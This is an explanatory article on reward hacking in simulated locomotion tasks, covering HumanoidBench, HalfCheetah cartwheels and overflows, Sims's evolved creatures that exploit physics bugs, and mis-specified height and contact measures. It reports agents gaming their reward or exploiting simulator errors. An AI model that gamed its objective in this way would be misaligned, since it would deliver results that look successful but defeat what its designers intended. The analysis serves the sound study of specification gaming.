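
Adding an upper bound doesn't necessarily make a height term strict. In HumanoidBench's crawling task, the head and the torso sensor should both stay between 0.6 and 1 m, but the margin is 1 m and the height term makes up only a quarter of the reward. With the default slope, a robot that dragged itself along with its head and torso sensor at 0.1 m would lose about 0.11 out of a maximum reward of 1 for its height.

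### Testing the tasks with learning agents

Before releasing the suite, Tassa and colleagues worried about unstable physics, which learning agents are good at exploiting, as Karl Sims had warned in 1994. They also worried about unintended solutions, which they call cheats. Testers had spent more than ten person-years on the Atari games that researchers use as benchmarks, but people can't test a humanoid with 21 joints by playing it with a keyboard.

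They therefore ran several learning agents on every task and revised each one until they were satisfied that the physics was stable and non-exploitable, and that at least one agent solved the task correctly. Tasks that an agent could solve went into the benchmarking set, and the rest into a separate set of extras.

A score alone can't show that a solution is correct, because an agent that cheats may also score well, so somebody has to look at the behaviour. The suite can change the colours in the scene in proportion to the reward, and the later software includes a viewer in which a person can push the simulated body with a mouse. Tassa and colleagues say that such visual debugging is often critical when an agent finds an exploit in the physics.

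This procedure can find exploits but can't rule them out, because it covers only the behaviours that those algorithms reached with the computing time they had. In one task from the suite's own benchmark, a robot arm must bring a ball to a target. After 100 million steps, D4PG scored 895.9 out of 1,000, while DDPG scored 0.6 and A3C scored 0.4. Testing with only DDPG and A3C would have missed the intended solution, and could miss an unintended one just as easily.

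Fixing known exploits may not stop agents from finding new ones. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how agents playing hide-and-seek in a MuJoCo world kept discovering physics bugs after the developers fixed an earlier flaw.

Test results also apply only to the version of the task that was tested. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) reimplements the suite for graphics processors and changes some of the body models for speed. In the acrobot task, for example, it limits the engine's constraint solver to two iterations. The developers trained two algorithms, PPO and SAC, on all the tasks they ported, with five random seeds each. Watching the trained agents could reveal new exploits, but the published reward curves don't show whether an agent earned its reward through a clever gait or an exploit.

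Later reports on similar rewards and bodies mostly describe unnatural movement rather than broken physics. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes a humanoid whose designers used one of DeepMind's models to make its joint ranges more natural. This made training more stable, but policies optimised purely for reward could still produce unnatural movement. Whether such movement counts as cheating depends on the task. Tassa and colleagues accept running backwards or sideways as a valid solution for their humanoid and say this freedom helps exploration.

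### What a planner did with the same kind of reward

Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024), in *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control*, tested the HumanoidBench rewards with a different kind of optimiser, model predictive control, which needs no training. At each step, it searches for a good sequence of actions over a short simulated future, carries out the first action and plans again. Their standing and walking rewards multiply tolerance() terms, and the term for head height reaches its maximum at 1.65 m or more.

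On the walking task, the planner did well for the first two seconds, but its median reward dropped almost to zero when the simulation continued. On the standing task, adding terms for balance, posture and smooth control reduced the robot's average squared joint velocity from 1.49 to 0.01. With the extra terms, the walking robot kept the maximum reward of 1 throughout the longer run.

Meser and colleagues blame both uninformative rewards and short episodes, which give a controller no reason to end in a stable position. For walking, the short planning horizon seems a better explanation. The planner looked only 0.35 seconds ahead, so it could lean into a fall whose consequences came later than that, regardless of when the episode ended. A policy trained on long episodes with a high discount factor would take those consequences into account.

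Sources also disagree about the length of the episodes. Meser and colleagues put it at two seconds, but HumanoidBench specifies 1,000 steps at 50 actions per second, or 20 seconds. They may have counted physics steps of 0.002 seconds, in which case their criticism applies less to agents trained on the benchmark as its developers describe it.

### How newer tasks treat falls

Newer work hasn't settled on either approach. *Dream-MPC* (2026) evaluates a planning method on 24 tasks from three suites, with fixed episode lengths and no termination conditions. Eight of these tasks come from HumanoidBench, where the original walking task ends if the pelvis drops below 0.2 m. That limit is so low that it mainly detects a robot already on the floor, so removing it changes little about the posture needed for a high reward.

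ManiSkill's adaptation of the suite's humanoid does end the episode if the torso's height leaves the range from 0.7 to 2 m. The code includes a harder version without this rule, but it is disabled. (The documentation gives the upper limit as 1 m, which can't be right, because the torso starts at 1.3 m.) The walking reward is the average of the suite-style product and a constant 1, so a humanoid within the range earns at least 0.5 per step. This brings back the survival bonus, which gives the agent a reason to stand still.

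Termination also allowed ManiSkill's developers to simplify the physics. They turned off contact between the floor and every part of the body except the feet, since the episode would end soon after a fall. If a user removed the height limit without restoring those contacts, a falling torso would pass through the floor.

*MIMIC-MJX* (2025), a framework for simulating animal movement, combines termination with a stricter reward. The reward is 1 at the target speed and falls gradually to 0 when the body stands still or moves at twice that speed. The episode ends if the torso drops below 3 cm or tilts by more than 60 degrees.

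*Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026) varies the fall rule experimentally. It compares simulated bodies of different shapes, so it sets the minimum torso height as a fraction of each body's starting height. Setting the fraction to zero turns off the fall rule, but an upper limit remains at three times the starting height or 2 m, whichever is greater. The paper scores the trained policies under several fall rules, including one that permits falls, and reports that the training protocol changes which body shapes appear best.

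## HalfCheetah: cartwheels where no posture is forbidden

HalfCheetah, another of Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks, sets no limit on the body's posture or speed. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* describes a two-dimensional runner with nine body parts and six motorised joints, three in each of its two legs. The agent must make it run to the right as fast as possible. The task has no healthy range or survival bonus and never terminates, so a cheetah that lands on its back can keep earning reward in that position.

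The reward for a step is

$$r = \frac{\Delta x}{0.05} - 0.1\,\lVert a \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance moved and 0.05 seconds is the length of a step, made up of five physics steps of 0.01 seconds. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds. When the rewards are added up, all the positions between the first and the last cancel out:

$$G = 20\,(x_{1000} - x_0) - \text{control costs}.$$

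The return therefore depends on how far the body travels and how much torque it uses, regardless of its posture. A return of 10,000 means about 500 m in 50 seconds, an average of 10 m/s. A return of 50,000 means about 2,500 m in the same time, at 50 m/s, or 180 km/h. The control penalty hardly affects these figures, since six torques between −1 and 1 can reduce the reward by at most 0.6 per step.

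Agents reached both speeds in experiments that Zhang, Rajan and colleagues reported in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The experiments tested whether an automatic search could beat human experts at choosing a learning algorithm's hyperparameters, the settings that a person normally fixes before training.

### The planner and the searches

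The algorithm they tuned, PETS, is a form of model predictive control, like the planner that Meser and colleagues tested, but it plans with a learned model of the body. After each episode, it trains several neural networks on all the data so far to predict the next state. To choose an action, it samples action sequences, predicts the outcome of each, keeps the best ones and samples new sequences close to them, repeating this for a few rounds. By default, it uses 500 sequences, each 30 steps (1.5 seconds) long.

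The networks can make mistakes, but they only help choose the actions. MuJoCo then moves the body and determines the reward, so an agent can't get a high return just by having an overoptimistic model.

Zhang and colleagues split the hyperparameters into two groups and tuned each while leaving the other at its defaults. One group controls how the networks train, and the other controls the planner, including how many sequences it samples and how far ahead it looks. Every agent that completed its training ran for 300 episodes, a little over four hours of simulated time.

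They compared four search methods. Random search tried 40 hyperparameter settings and kept each one fixed throughout training. Hyperband also used fixed settings but dropped the weaker agents early. Population-based training ran many agents in parallel and, every five episodes, replaced the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth. It then altered the copies' settings, so settings could change during training. The fourth method added backtracking to population-based training. It kept an archive of the best agents from any point in training and periodically used them to replace agents that were doing badly.

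### From stumbling to cartwheels

When population-based training tuned the networks' settings, the five best agents averaged a return of around 50,000. Some of the tuned agents cartwheeled continuously instead of running, which let them build up far more speed. In some runs, the agent moved so fast that the simulator failed with an overflow error, which ended its training.

The high returns recurred when Zhang and colleagues took the best settings from each search and trained new agents with five random seeds. The best of these agents reached about ten times the return of agents with hand-tuned settings, and some runs overflowed again. Random search and Hyperband did better in this test than either population-based method, so the cartwheel doesn't depend on changing the settings during training.

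*The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains how the gait develops. An agent stumbles and flips over, learns to turn the flip into a cartwheel, and then chains cartwheels together. The initial fall would be an accident in running, but it is a necessary first step toward rolling.

Most falls don't help the agent, though. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained 40 agents that differed only in how far ahead they planned. The worst agents kept falling and never learned anything useful. Their networks predicted their own recent data better than the best agents' networks predicted theirs, because the worst agents' data consisted almost entirely of similar failures. Agents with short planning horizons did well in the first ten episodes but never learned the faster gaits.

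### Why backtracking found running

When the searches tuned the planner's settings, most agents trained with backtracking learned to run fast but not to roll, and finished with returns around 10,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to backtracking, which replaces agents that stumble or fall with ones that run well.

Suppose a good runner gets a return of 10,000 per episode, and another agent starts flipping over and gets 4,000 while it learns to control the movement. The search scores agents by their average return over the last three episodes, so the second agent scores much lower. Ordinary population-based training might discard it too, but would compare it only with other agents at the same stage. Backtracking also compares it with the best agents from earlier in training.

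This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Random search never replaces a fallen agent, yet most of its agents also finished around 10,000 when it tuned the planner. Backtracking may not have prevented the cartwheel in the searches that tuned the networks' settings, either. The plot for those searches shows four methods and has four "Simulation Broken" labels, which suggests that agents trained with backtracking also reached extreme speeds.

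The result suggests that a rule against poor performance during training can keep agents from learning an unwanted behaviour if they have to get worse before they can learn it. But such a rule is a weak substitute for a limit on posture. It would also discard an agent that stumbled for a while on its way to a better running style. And if an agent learned to cartwheel before the search replaced it, its high return would put it in the archive, and backtracking would then help spread the cartwheel.

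### The warning about accelerations

Lambert and colleagues report that when a run failed, MuJoCo printed messages such as "Nan, Inf or huge value in QACC at DOF 0". QACC is the engine's list of accelerations, one for each independent direction in which the body can move or turn. DOF 0 is the first of these degrees of freedom, which for HalfCheetah is the horizontal movement that the task rewards. "Inf" stands for infinity, and "Nan" means "not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as infinity minus infinity.

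MuJoCo's *Globals* sets the threshold for a "huge" value at $10^{10}$. An acceleration of $10^{10}$ m/s² would change the body's speed by 100,000 km/s, about a third of the speed of light, in a single physics step. The check therefore detects a simulation that has already broken down. A cheetah cartwheeling at 50 m/s would not trigger it, even if small errors in the physics were adding to its speed.

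The example message gives the time as 40.42 seconds, about four fifths of the way through an episode. According to MuJoCo's *Functions*, the engine resets the simulation when it finds such a value. If the episode then continued, a cheetah that had averaged 50 m/s would move from about 2,020 m back to the start. The reward for that step would be about −40,000, which would cancel everything the agent had earned. In the experiments, the affected agents stopped training instead.

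Either way, the agent gains nothing from the overflow itself. The reward encourages it to go faster, and the crash is a side effect.

### Two separate faults

The cheetah can cartwheel because no part of the program refers to running or to staying upright, even though the task is described as running. Perfect simulated physics would not change this. Whether the cartwheel counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer would accept. A designer who wanted a controller for a running robot would reject it, but one who was comparing optimisers might not mind.

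The overflow is a numerical failure. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a bug in MuJoCo in one place and to a bug in the HalfCheetah environment in another, where they write that the agent's forward speed can go up to infinity. The environment's lack of a speed limit can't explain an infinite speed, because the motors have limited torque. With correct physics, they could raise the body's speed only at a limited rate, so it would still be finite after 50 seconds.

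A rough estimate shows why contact with the ground is harder to calculate at this speed. If the cheetah rolled like a wheel with a radius of 0.5 m, at 50 m/s it would turn by 1 radian (57 degrees) in each physics step. The engine would calculate ground contact only about six times per turn, compared with about 31 times at 10 m/s. A limb could be well above the ground in one step and deep inside it in the next, and the engine would need a very large force to push it out.

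It's less clear whether integration error also contributed to the speeds reached before the overflow. If it did, the cartwheel was a simulator exploit as well as a loophole in the task. MuJoCo can record the body's kinetic and potential energy, and its documentation associates instability with rising energy. The motors also add energy, so a useful test would compare the increase with the work done by the motors. Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison or any runs with a smaller time step, so their result doesn't settle the question.

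### Three possible fixes

The most direct way to exclude cartwheels is a posture limit, and researchers had already tried one. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) describes a HalfCheetah that tended to turn upside down as its speed increased. The paper's method used a different planner, gave the body's inclination more weight in the reward, and stopped controlling the body once the inclination passed 90 degrees in either direction. This rule excludes cartwheels completely because a cartwheel has to pass through that angle.

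A posture limit would affect speed only indirectly. Agents that stayed upright in the 2021 experiments averaged about 10 m/s, well below the speeds of the cartwheelers, but an agent could still find a much faster upright gait. Ending the episode when the limit is broken would also give an untrained agent a reason to fall at once, as in Hopper with negative rewards, because HalfCheetah has no survival bonus to offset its control costs.

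A designer who prefers a penalty to termination has to account for full turns. HalfCheetah's torso angle is unbounded, so after a full turn the body is upright again but the angle is about 6.28 radians instead of 0. A penalty based on the raw angle would continue even though the posture was fine. Using the cosine of the angle avoids this because the cosine is the same after every full turn.

A smaller time step addresses the numerical failure but does not prevent the cartwheel. Simulately's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a community guide to robot simulators, lists a large time step among the common causes of the QACC warning, along with large joint forces and severe self-collisions. It suggests reducing the step from 0.005 to 0.002 seconds; HalfCheetah's default is 0.01. To keep the time between actions at 0.05 seconds with the 0.002-second step, the designer would have to raise the number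 of physics steps per action from 5 to 25.

With a step of 0.002 seconds, a body moving at 50 m/s covers 10 cm per physics step, the same as a body moving at 10 m/s with the default. This should make the simulation more reliable at 50 m/s, but the agent would still earn more reward for going faster, and the same problem could return at a higher speed. The simulation would also need five times as many physics steps, which is why Tassa and colleagues describe the choice of time step as a trade-off between stability and simulation speed.

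The third fix is to stop paying for extra speed. The cheetah in the DeepMind Control Suite earns

$$r = \max\big(0,\; \min(v/10,\; 1)\big),$$

where $v$ is its forward speed in metres per second. Capping the reward removes the incentive that drove agents towards the overflow, although the physics would be just as unreliable if an agent went that fast anyway.

The cap doesn't prevent cartwheels, because a cheetah that rolls at 10 m/s earns as much as one that runs at that speed. An agent might learn to roll if that got it to 10 m/s sooner. The cap also makes the task less useful for comparing very good runners, because those in Zhang and colleagues' experiments already averaged about 10 m/s. To address both problems, a designer could combine the cap with a posture limit and check the physics with a smaller time step.

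### HalfCheetah since 2021

Lambert and colleagues concluded that existing algorithms had more potential than people thought, and that the field needed new benchmarks. The second conclusion has stronger support, because once some agents cartwheel and others run, a higher return no longer shows that an agent runs better. The tenfold improvement therefore comes partly from the task's lack of limits.

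Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, later described the cartwheel as simulator exploitation in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*. He notes that DeepMind had added it to its list of examples of specification gaming, another name for much of reward hacking. He also warns that researchers' pride in a surprising solution can distract them from the problems such behaviour would cause in a deployed system.

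More recent searches on HalfCheetah have reached much lower returns. *ALMAB-DC* (2026) compares methods for choosing hyperparameters, and its best average return is 9,602. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an automated search whose last improvement, from 6,242 to 7,622, came from settings that made the agent explore more. If both used the default reward and episode length, these returns correspond to average speeds of 9.6 and 7.6 m/s. Greater exploration therefore doesn't necessarily lead to the extreme speeds of 2021, though we can't tell from a return alone whether an agent was running or rolling.

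The loophole is still there in version 5 of the environment. Gymnasium's documentation lists no change to the default reward or the rule for ending episodes since version 3, which Zhang and colleagues used.

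## Evolved creatures: free energy and misread height

In HalfCheetah, the designers fixed the body and left only its movements to the agent. In the early 1990s, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims let a search program design the body as well. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows the resulting creatures, which are made of blocks and swim, walk, jump, follow a target or compete for a green cube.

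The program used simulated evolution. Each creature grew from a set of virtual genes, which specified its blocks, its joints and a control network that turned sensor readings into torques. After about ten seconds of simulated time, the program gave the creature a fitness score, such as its average speed. It kept the best fifth of a population of about 300 and replaced the rest with offspring, made by copying or combining the survivors' genes and altering them at random. Fitness has the same role as the return in reinforcement learning, except that evolution uses only one score for the whole trial.

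Sims warned that the creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that let energy leak into the simulation, and even round-off errors. He called relying on them to find bugs a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics program, though not the most practical one. His project page links to a video of "bloopers", in which creatures cheat in unexpected ways.

Most of the details come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020). The paper collects first-hand anecdotes from researchers who work with simulated evolution, and Sims is a co-author. The 32 anecdotes are a "greatest hits" selection from 90 submissions, so we can't use them to estimate how often such exploits occur.

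### Creatures that hit themselves

A creature shouldn't be able to jump by hitting itself. When two of its parts collide, they push each other equally hard in opposite directions, so the collision doesn't change the momentum of the whole body. Only an outside force, such as the ground pushing up on it, can make it jump.

In Sims's jumping trials, some creatures took off by knocking the corners of two body parts together. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a bug in the code that detects and resolves collisions. They don't explain what the code got wrong, but it would be enough for the two forces not to cancel. If the engine applies a force $f_1$ to one block and $f_2$ to the other for a time step $h$, the body as a whole gains momentum

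$$\Delta p = h\,(f_1 + f_2),$$

which is zero only if $f_2 = -f_1$. Other creatures reportedly grew paddle-like limbs and moved along by hitting themselves with them, because the simulator did not conserve momentum correctly.

These jumps came from errors in simulated contact, not from a flaw in the fitness measure. The creatures did leave the simulated ground, so a stricter definition of jumping would still have counted them. Similar contact errors occur in reinforcement learning tasks, including Ant mazes and a game of hide-and-seek.

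### Swimmers that twitched

Sims's simulator at first advanced time with the simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movement but built up errors when parts moved fast. According to Lehman and colleagues, some of his swimming creatures exploited these errors by twitching small body parts rapidly, gaining free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

A weight on a spring shows where the energy comes from. Let $x$ be its displacement, $v$ its velocity and $\omega$ its natural frequency in radians per second. A real spring without friction would oscillate forever with the same energy. The explicit Euler method computes each step of length $h$ as though the velocity and the spring force kept their starting values throughout the step:

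$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n .$$

The energy per unit of mass is $E = \tfrac12 v^2 + \tfrac12 \omega^2 x^2$. Substituting the new values gives

$$E_{n+1} = \tfrac12 (v_n - h\omega^2 x_n)^2 + \tfrac12 \omega^2 (x_n + h v_n)^2 = \big(1 + (\omega h)^2\big)\, E_n ,$$

because the terms containing $x_n v_n$ cancel. The energy therefore grows on every step, whatever the weight is doing.

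The energy grows much faster at higher frequencies. With $h = 0.01$ seconds and $\omega = 5$, a little less than one oscillation per second, ten steps add about 2.5 percent to the energy. With $\omega = 50$, ten steps multiply it by about 9.3. A designer who tested the simulator with slow movements could easily miss the problem.

Water resistance hides the error even better. If drag drains energy at a rate $c$ per second, the long-run factor per step becomes

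$$1 - ch + (\omega h)^2 ,$$

so the energy grows only if $\omega^2 h > c$. Suppose that $c = 1$. The slow oscillator gains at a rate of 0.25 per second and loses more than that to drag, so it settles down as it should. The fast one gains at a rate of 25 per second, and the drag can't keep up.

This also suggests why the creatures used small parts. In Sims's published version, a joint's strength grows with the cross-section of the parts it connects, while their mass grows with their volume. Halving every dimension of the parts cuts the joint's strength to a quarter but their mass to an eighth, so the creature can shake smaller parts harder for their weight.

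The spring is only a model of a twitching limb, since a swimmer's control network also drives its joints. Lehman and colleagues don't report the time step or the speed of the twitching, so the figures here illustrate the error but don't reconstruct it.

### Better integration and smaller steps

A small change to the method stops this growth. Semi-implicit Euler updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position:

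$$v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n, \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_{n+1} .$$

Working through the algebra shows that the quantity

$$v^2 + \omega^2 x^2 - h\omega^2 x v$$

stays exactly the same from one step to the next. It differs from twice the true energy only by the last term, so the computed energy rises and falls within each oscillation but doesn't build up. This holds as long as $\omega h$ is below 2. With $h = 0.01$, the limit is 200 radians per second, or about 32 oscillations per second, and anything faster blows up.

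The table compares the two methods over 0.1 seconds of simulated time.

| Method and time step | Slow oscillator ($\omega = 5$) | Fast oscillator ($\omega = 50$) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, 0.01 s | grows by 2.5% | grows to 9.3 times |
| Explicit, 0.001 s | grows by 0.25% | grows by 28% |
| Semi-implicit, 0.01 s | varies by up to 5% | varies by up to 67% |
| Semi-implicit, 0.001 s | varies by up to 0.5% | varies by up to 5% |

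Smaller steps alone are a weak defence. With the explicit method, cutting the step to a tenth of its length reduces the fast oscillator's growth from ninefold to 28 percent, but the growth is ninefold again for a limb that oscillates three times as fast.

Shorter time steps also require more computing time. *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets* reports a comment by Sims that the physics took more than 95 percent of his system's computing time. If the time spent on physics is proportional to the number of steps, using steps a tenth as long would make a run take more than nine times as long. A typical run of 100 generations, which took about three hours on a 32-processor supercomputer, would then have taken more than a day.

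Sims's published work used a more accurate integrator, a Runge-Kutta method that estimates its own error and shortens the step when the error is large. A twitching creature therefore takes longer to simulate. Sims's program also skipped the slowest simulations in each generation to keep processors from sitting idle, which may have further disadvantaged creatures that were hard to simulate.

An adjustable time step can also create a loophole if the creature can influence it. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used shorter steps for robots with more cells, which were assumed to be less stable. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, and the engine pushed them out again. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

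If the force that pushes a cell out of the ground acts like a spring of stiffness $k$, the simulator adds about $\tfrac12 k d^2$ of energy to a cell that reaches depth $d$ without resistance. A cell falling at speed $v$ can sink by up to $vh$ in one time step of length $h$, so doubling the step can quadruple the added energy. Semi-implicit integration wouldn't reliably prevent this, because the guarantee above assumes a spring that is always attached, and ground contact switches on and off. The researchers increased the damping on contact, raised the robots' minimum size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

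In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system with a commercial physics engine and a time step of 0.05 seconds. Some creatures evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve, and their body parts flew off in random directions. The researchers abandoned a trial once a creature had caused too many engine warnings or its parts were moving impossibly fast, which is in effect a termination rule based on whether the simulation is still working properly. They expected any evolutionary system of this kind to need similar checks, whichever engine it used.

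### Height as a measure of success

Even with accurate physics, a creature can score well without doing what the designer wanted. Sims first scored walking by average speed over the ground during a ten-second trial. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking. Some somersaulted to go further.

A uniform tower of height $H$ that topples without slipping moves its centre of mass forward by $H/2$. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of $H/20$ metres per second, so a 20-metre tower would average 1 m/s with no control. The score keeps rising with height, and a small change in the genes is enough to make the tower taller.

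Sims first ran each simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go, and only then began to score. He didn't limit height, so tall creatures could still evolve, but they would already be on the ground when the trial began.

As a second measure in the contests over the cube, he started each creature behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so taller creatures had to start further back. Some creatures still reached the cube by falling forward onto it with a limb outstretched, although this now took some active movement.

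Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, had trouble with height in a jumping task. He first scored each creature by the greatest height that its centre of gravity reached:

$$F = \max_t\, z_{\text{cg}}(t) .$$

Lehman and colleagues report that this usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. If such a creature is uniform, its centre of gravity starts at 7.5 cm and peaks at roughly 14.5 cm. A uniform, motionless tower 29 cm tall would get the same score. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved.

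Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block was lowest at the start. If that block is number $k$, the new measure is

$$F = \max_t\, z_k(t) .$$

A standing tower now scores nothing, because its lowest block stays on the ground. But some very tall creatures scored almost ten times better than before, which looked like a breakthrough in jumping until Krcah watched them move. They were long poles with a few large blocks at the top. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air as they turned over.

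The measure fails because it fixes the choice of block at the start. A better version picks the lowest block afresh at every moment:

$$F = \max_t\, \min_i\, z_i(t) .$$

This measures the clearance under the whole body. A pole that flips upside down scores zero while its head is on the ground. Sims described his own jumping measure as the maximum height of the lowest part of the creature, which can mean either formula. The clearance measure would still have rewarded his corner-knocking jumpers, because it is calculated from the simulated positions even when a physics error produced them.

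This mistake is easier to avoid when the body is fixed. In Hopper, a torso height of 0.7 m indicates roughly how far the leg has folded, because the designer chose the leg's length. If the search can change the body, the same height may only mean that the creature has evolved to be taller.

Position can mislead in the same way. Taylor and Massey rewarded creatures for how far their centre of mass moved. Some started the trial folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass without them travelling anywhere. Among other measures, the researchers tried the distance covered by the body part that moved least. Like the clearance measure, this depends on the worst-placed part.

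They thought that a careful enough definition could presumably rule out all the unwanted behaviour, but that writing one would defeat part of the purpose, which was to generate creatures from a simple task description. Even simple measures sometimes produced the swimming they wanted.

### The robot that walked on its elbows

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted to help a six-legged robot keep walking after damage to its legs or motors. Before any damage occurred, they used simulated evolution to collect many different ways of walking, so that the damaged robot could quickly try those most likely to work. In one of them, none of the robot's feet touched the ground. The researchers hadn't told it to minimise foot contact, so a badly chosen measure doesn't seem to explain the result.

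Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the best solution it finds in each cell of a grid. Each cell stood for one combination of the share of time each of the robot's six feet touched the ground, and the algorithm looked for the fastest gait in every cell. In one cell, no foot could ever touch the ground. The algorithm filled that cell, which the team had thought impossible, with a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

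Lehman and colleagues class this as a valid solution. They are right by the definition of reward hacking used so far, because the designers had no reason to reject it. A robot with damaged feet might well need such a gait. But the case shows how narrow a condition on contact can be. "No foot touches the ground" allows the rest of the leg to touch it, and the simulation ignored contact during the trial's first few tenths of a second, which gave the robot time to turn over.

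A condition on foot contact alone would not keep a robot off the ground altogether, because other parts of its body could still touch the ground. The condition would have to cover every part of the body.

### The aircraft that felt no force

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes that stop a landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program sets the brake pressure on the drums. Lehman and colleagues place the system on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt's *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998) describes one for a runway.

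The task has several limits on the state. The aircraft must stop within 335 metres, the force on the cable or tape must not exceed 360 kilonewtons, and the deceleration must not exceed 2.8 g, to protect the pilot. Another limit protects the aircraft's structure. The simulator added a penalty for each limit the program broke, and a perfect program scored zero.

Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded a gentle landing, although such a force would have been disastrous in reality.

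Feldt himself later said that the programs output a "not a number" value at a crucial point in the simulation. The two versions may describe the same fault, because in standard floating-point arithmetic a number that is too large becomes infinity instead of zero, and further calculation with infinity can produce "not a number".

The wording of a limit matters because any comparison with "not a number" is false. A rule that penalises the program if the force is greater than 360 kilonewtons will therefore miss a force that is "not a number", while a rule that penalises the program unless the force is at most 360 kilonewtons will catch it. Hopper's height check has the safer form. It requires the torso to be above 0.7 m, so a height that is "not a number" counts as unhealthy.

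The overflow in Feldt's simulator, unlike the one in HalfCheetah, earned a perfect score, so the search had a strong incentive to produce it.

Feldt's experiment, published in 1998, gives an idea of how hard the task was. It produced 80 programs and tested each on 10,000 landings with different masses and speeds. The best program broke at least one limit on 392 landings, and the average program on about 1,299. Feldt warned that the environment used to evaluate the programs must be free of errors, because every program depends on it.

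### From evolution to reinforcement learning

Evolution and reinforcement learning search differently, so one may find faults that the other cannot. Sims's program altered genes at random and used only a final score, whereas a reinforcement learning agent usually keeps the same body and uses the reward from each step to work out which actions to change.

Exploits that depend on the shape of the body mostly don't carry over to tasks where the body is fixed. An agent in Hopper can't grow into a tower, and an agent controlling a soft robot with a fixed body couldn't shed cells to get a longer time step. The underlying faults can still matter if a designer reuses the measure on several bodies, or lets an algorithm adjust the robot's design along with its controller.

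A fault in the score or the physics is part of the task, so either evolutionary search or reinforcement learning may run into it. In the clearest example in Lehman and colleagues, a team at the University of Freiburg applied evolution strategies, an evolutionary method, to the Atari game Q\*bert. The search found a previously unknown bug that raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. A standard reinforcement learning agent would not necessarily have found the same sequence of moves, but the bug was available to any agent that played the game.

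The two methods can also get stuck in similar ways. Taylor and Massey found that swimmers often evolved to give one strong push and then coast to a halt. These creatures beat most of their random competitors in the early generations, and the population could not easily evolve continuous swimming from there, much like the hopper that gets stuck diving. Sims had tried to discourage single pushes by giving more weight to speed near the end of the trial. Taylor and Massey found that this helped, but their populations still got stuck fairly often.

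Whether twitching carries over depends partly on how often the agent can act. Sims's control networks updated twice for every physics step, so a creature could reverse a force as fast as the simulator could register it. A Gymnasium agent has to hold each action for several physics steps. If it holds an action for $n$ steps, the fastest back-and-forth torque it can command has a frequency of

$$\omega = \frac{\pi}{n h} .$$

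This is about 63 radians per second for HalfCheetah, with $n = 5$ and $h = 0.01$, and about 393 for Hopper, with $n = 4$ and $h = 0.002$. Holding actions for longer therefore limits how fast an agent can shake a limb on purpose, but also makes the agent slower to correct its balance. It doesn't limit vibrations that the physics produces on its own, such as a foot bouncing in and out of the ground.

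## Ant mazes, hide-and-seek and a muscle model: limits enforced by simulated forces

Some of Sims's creatures took off because of a bug in the collision-handling code. The same kind of code enforces limits on where a body may go. The physics engine applies a force when the body reaches a wall, a floor or a joint stop, so these limits need no reward term or rule for ending the episode. They do depend on the force being strong enough, pointing the right way and being applied in time.

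### How MuJoCo pushes bodies apart

How far a body sinks into a wall depends on how MuJoCo calculates the force of its soft contacts. Let $r$ be the distance between the two surfaces, which is negative when they overlap, and let $\dot r$ be the rate at which it changes. MuJoCo's documentation defines a target acceleration that works like a damped spring:

$$a_{\text{ref}} = -b\,\dot r - k\,r .$$

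The stiffness $k$ sets how hard the spring pushes for a given overlap, and the damping $b$ slows the movement so that the body doesn't keep bouncing. The engine then mixes this target with $a_{\text{free}}$, the acceleration the body would have if the wall weren't there:

$$a = d\,a_{\text{ref}} + (1-d)\,a_{\text{free}} .$$

The impedance $d$ lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 would make the wall perfectly rigid, which MuJoCo doesn't allow, but a designer can set $d$ close to 1. The formula is exact only in a simplified case, but it describes the intended behaviour. It also applies to joint stops, where $r$ is the distance to the nearer end of the joint's range.

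For a body resting on the floor, $a$ and $\dot r$ are zero and $a_{\text{free}}$ is gravity pulling down, so

$$r = -\frac{(1-d)\,g}{d\,k} .$$

*MuJoCo Integration*, from the manual for the Newton simulator, gives MuJoCo's default contact settings as a time constant of 0.02 seconds and a damping ratio of 1. These correspond to a stiffness of about $1/0.02^2 = 2{,}500$ per second squared. With $d = 0.9$, the body sinks about 0.4 mm into the floor under gravity. If its motors pressed it down with ten times the force of gravity, it would sink about 4 mm. Steady pushing therefore moves a body only slightly into a thick wall.

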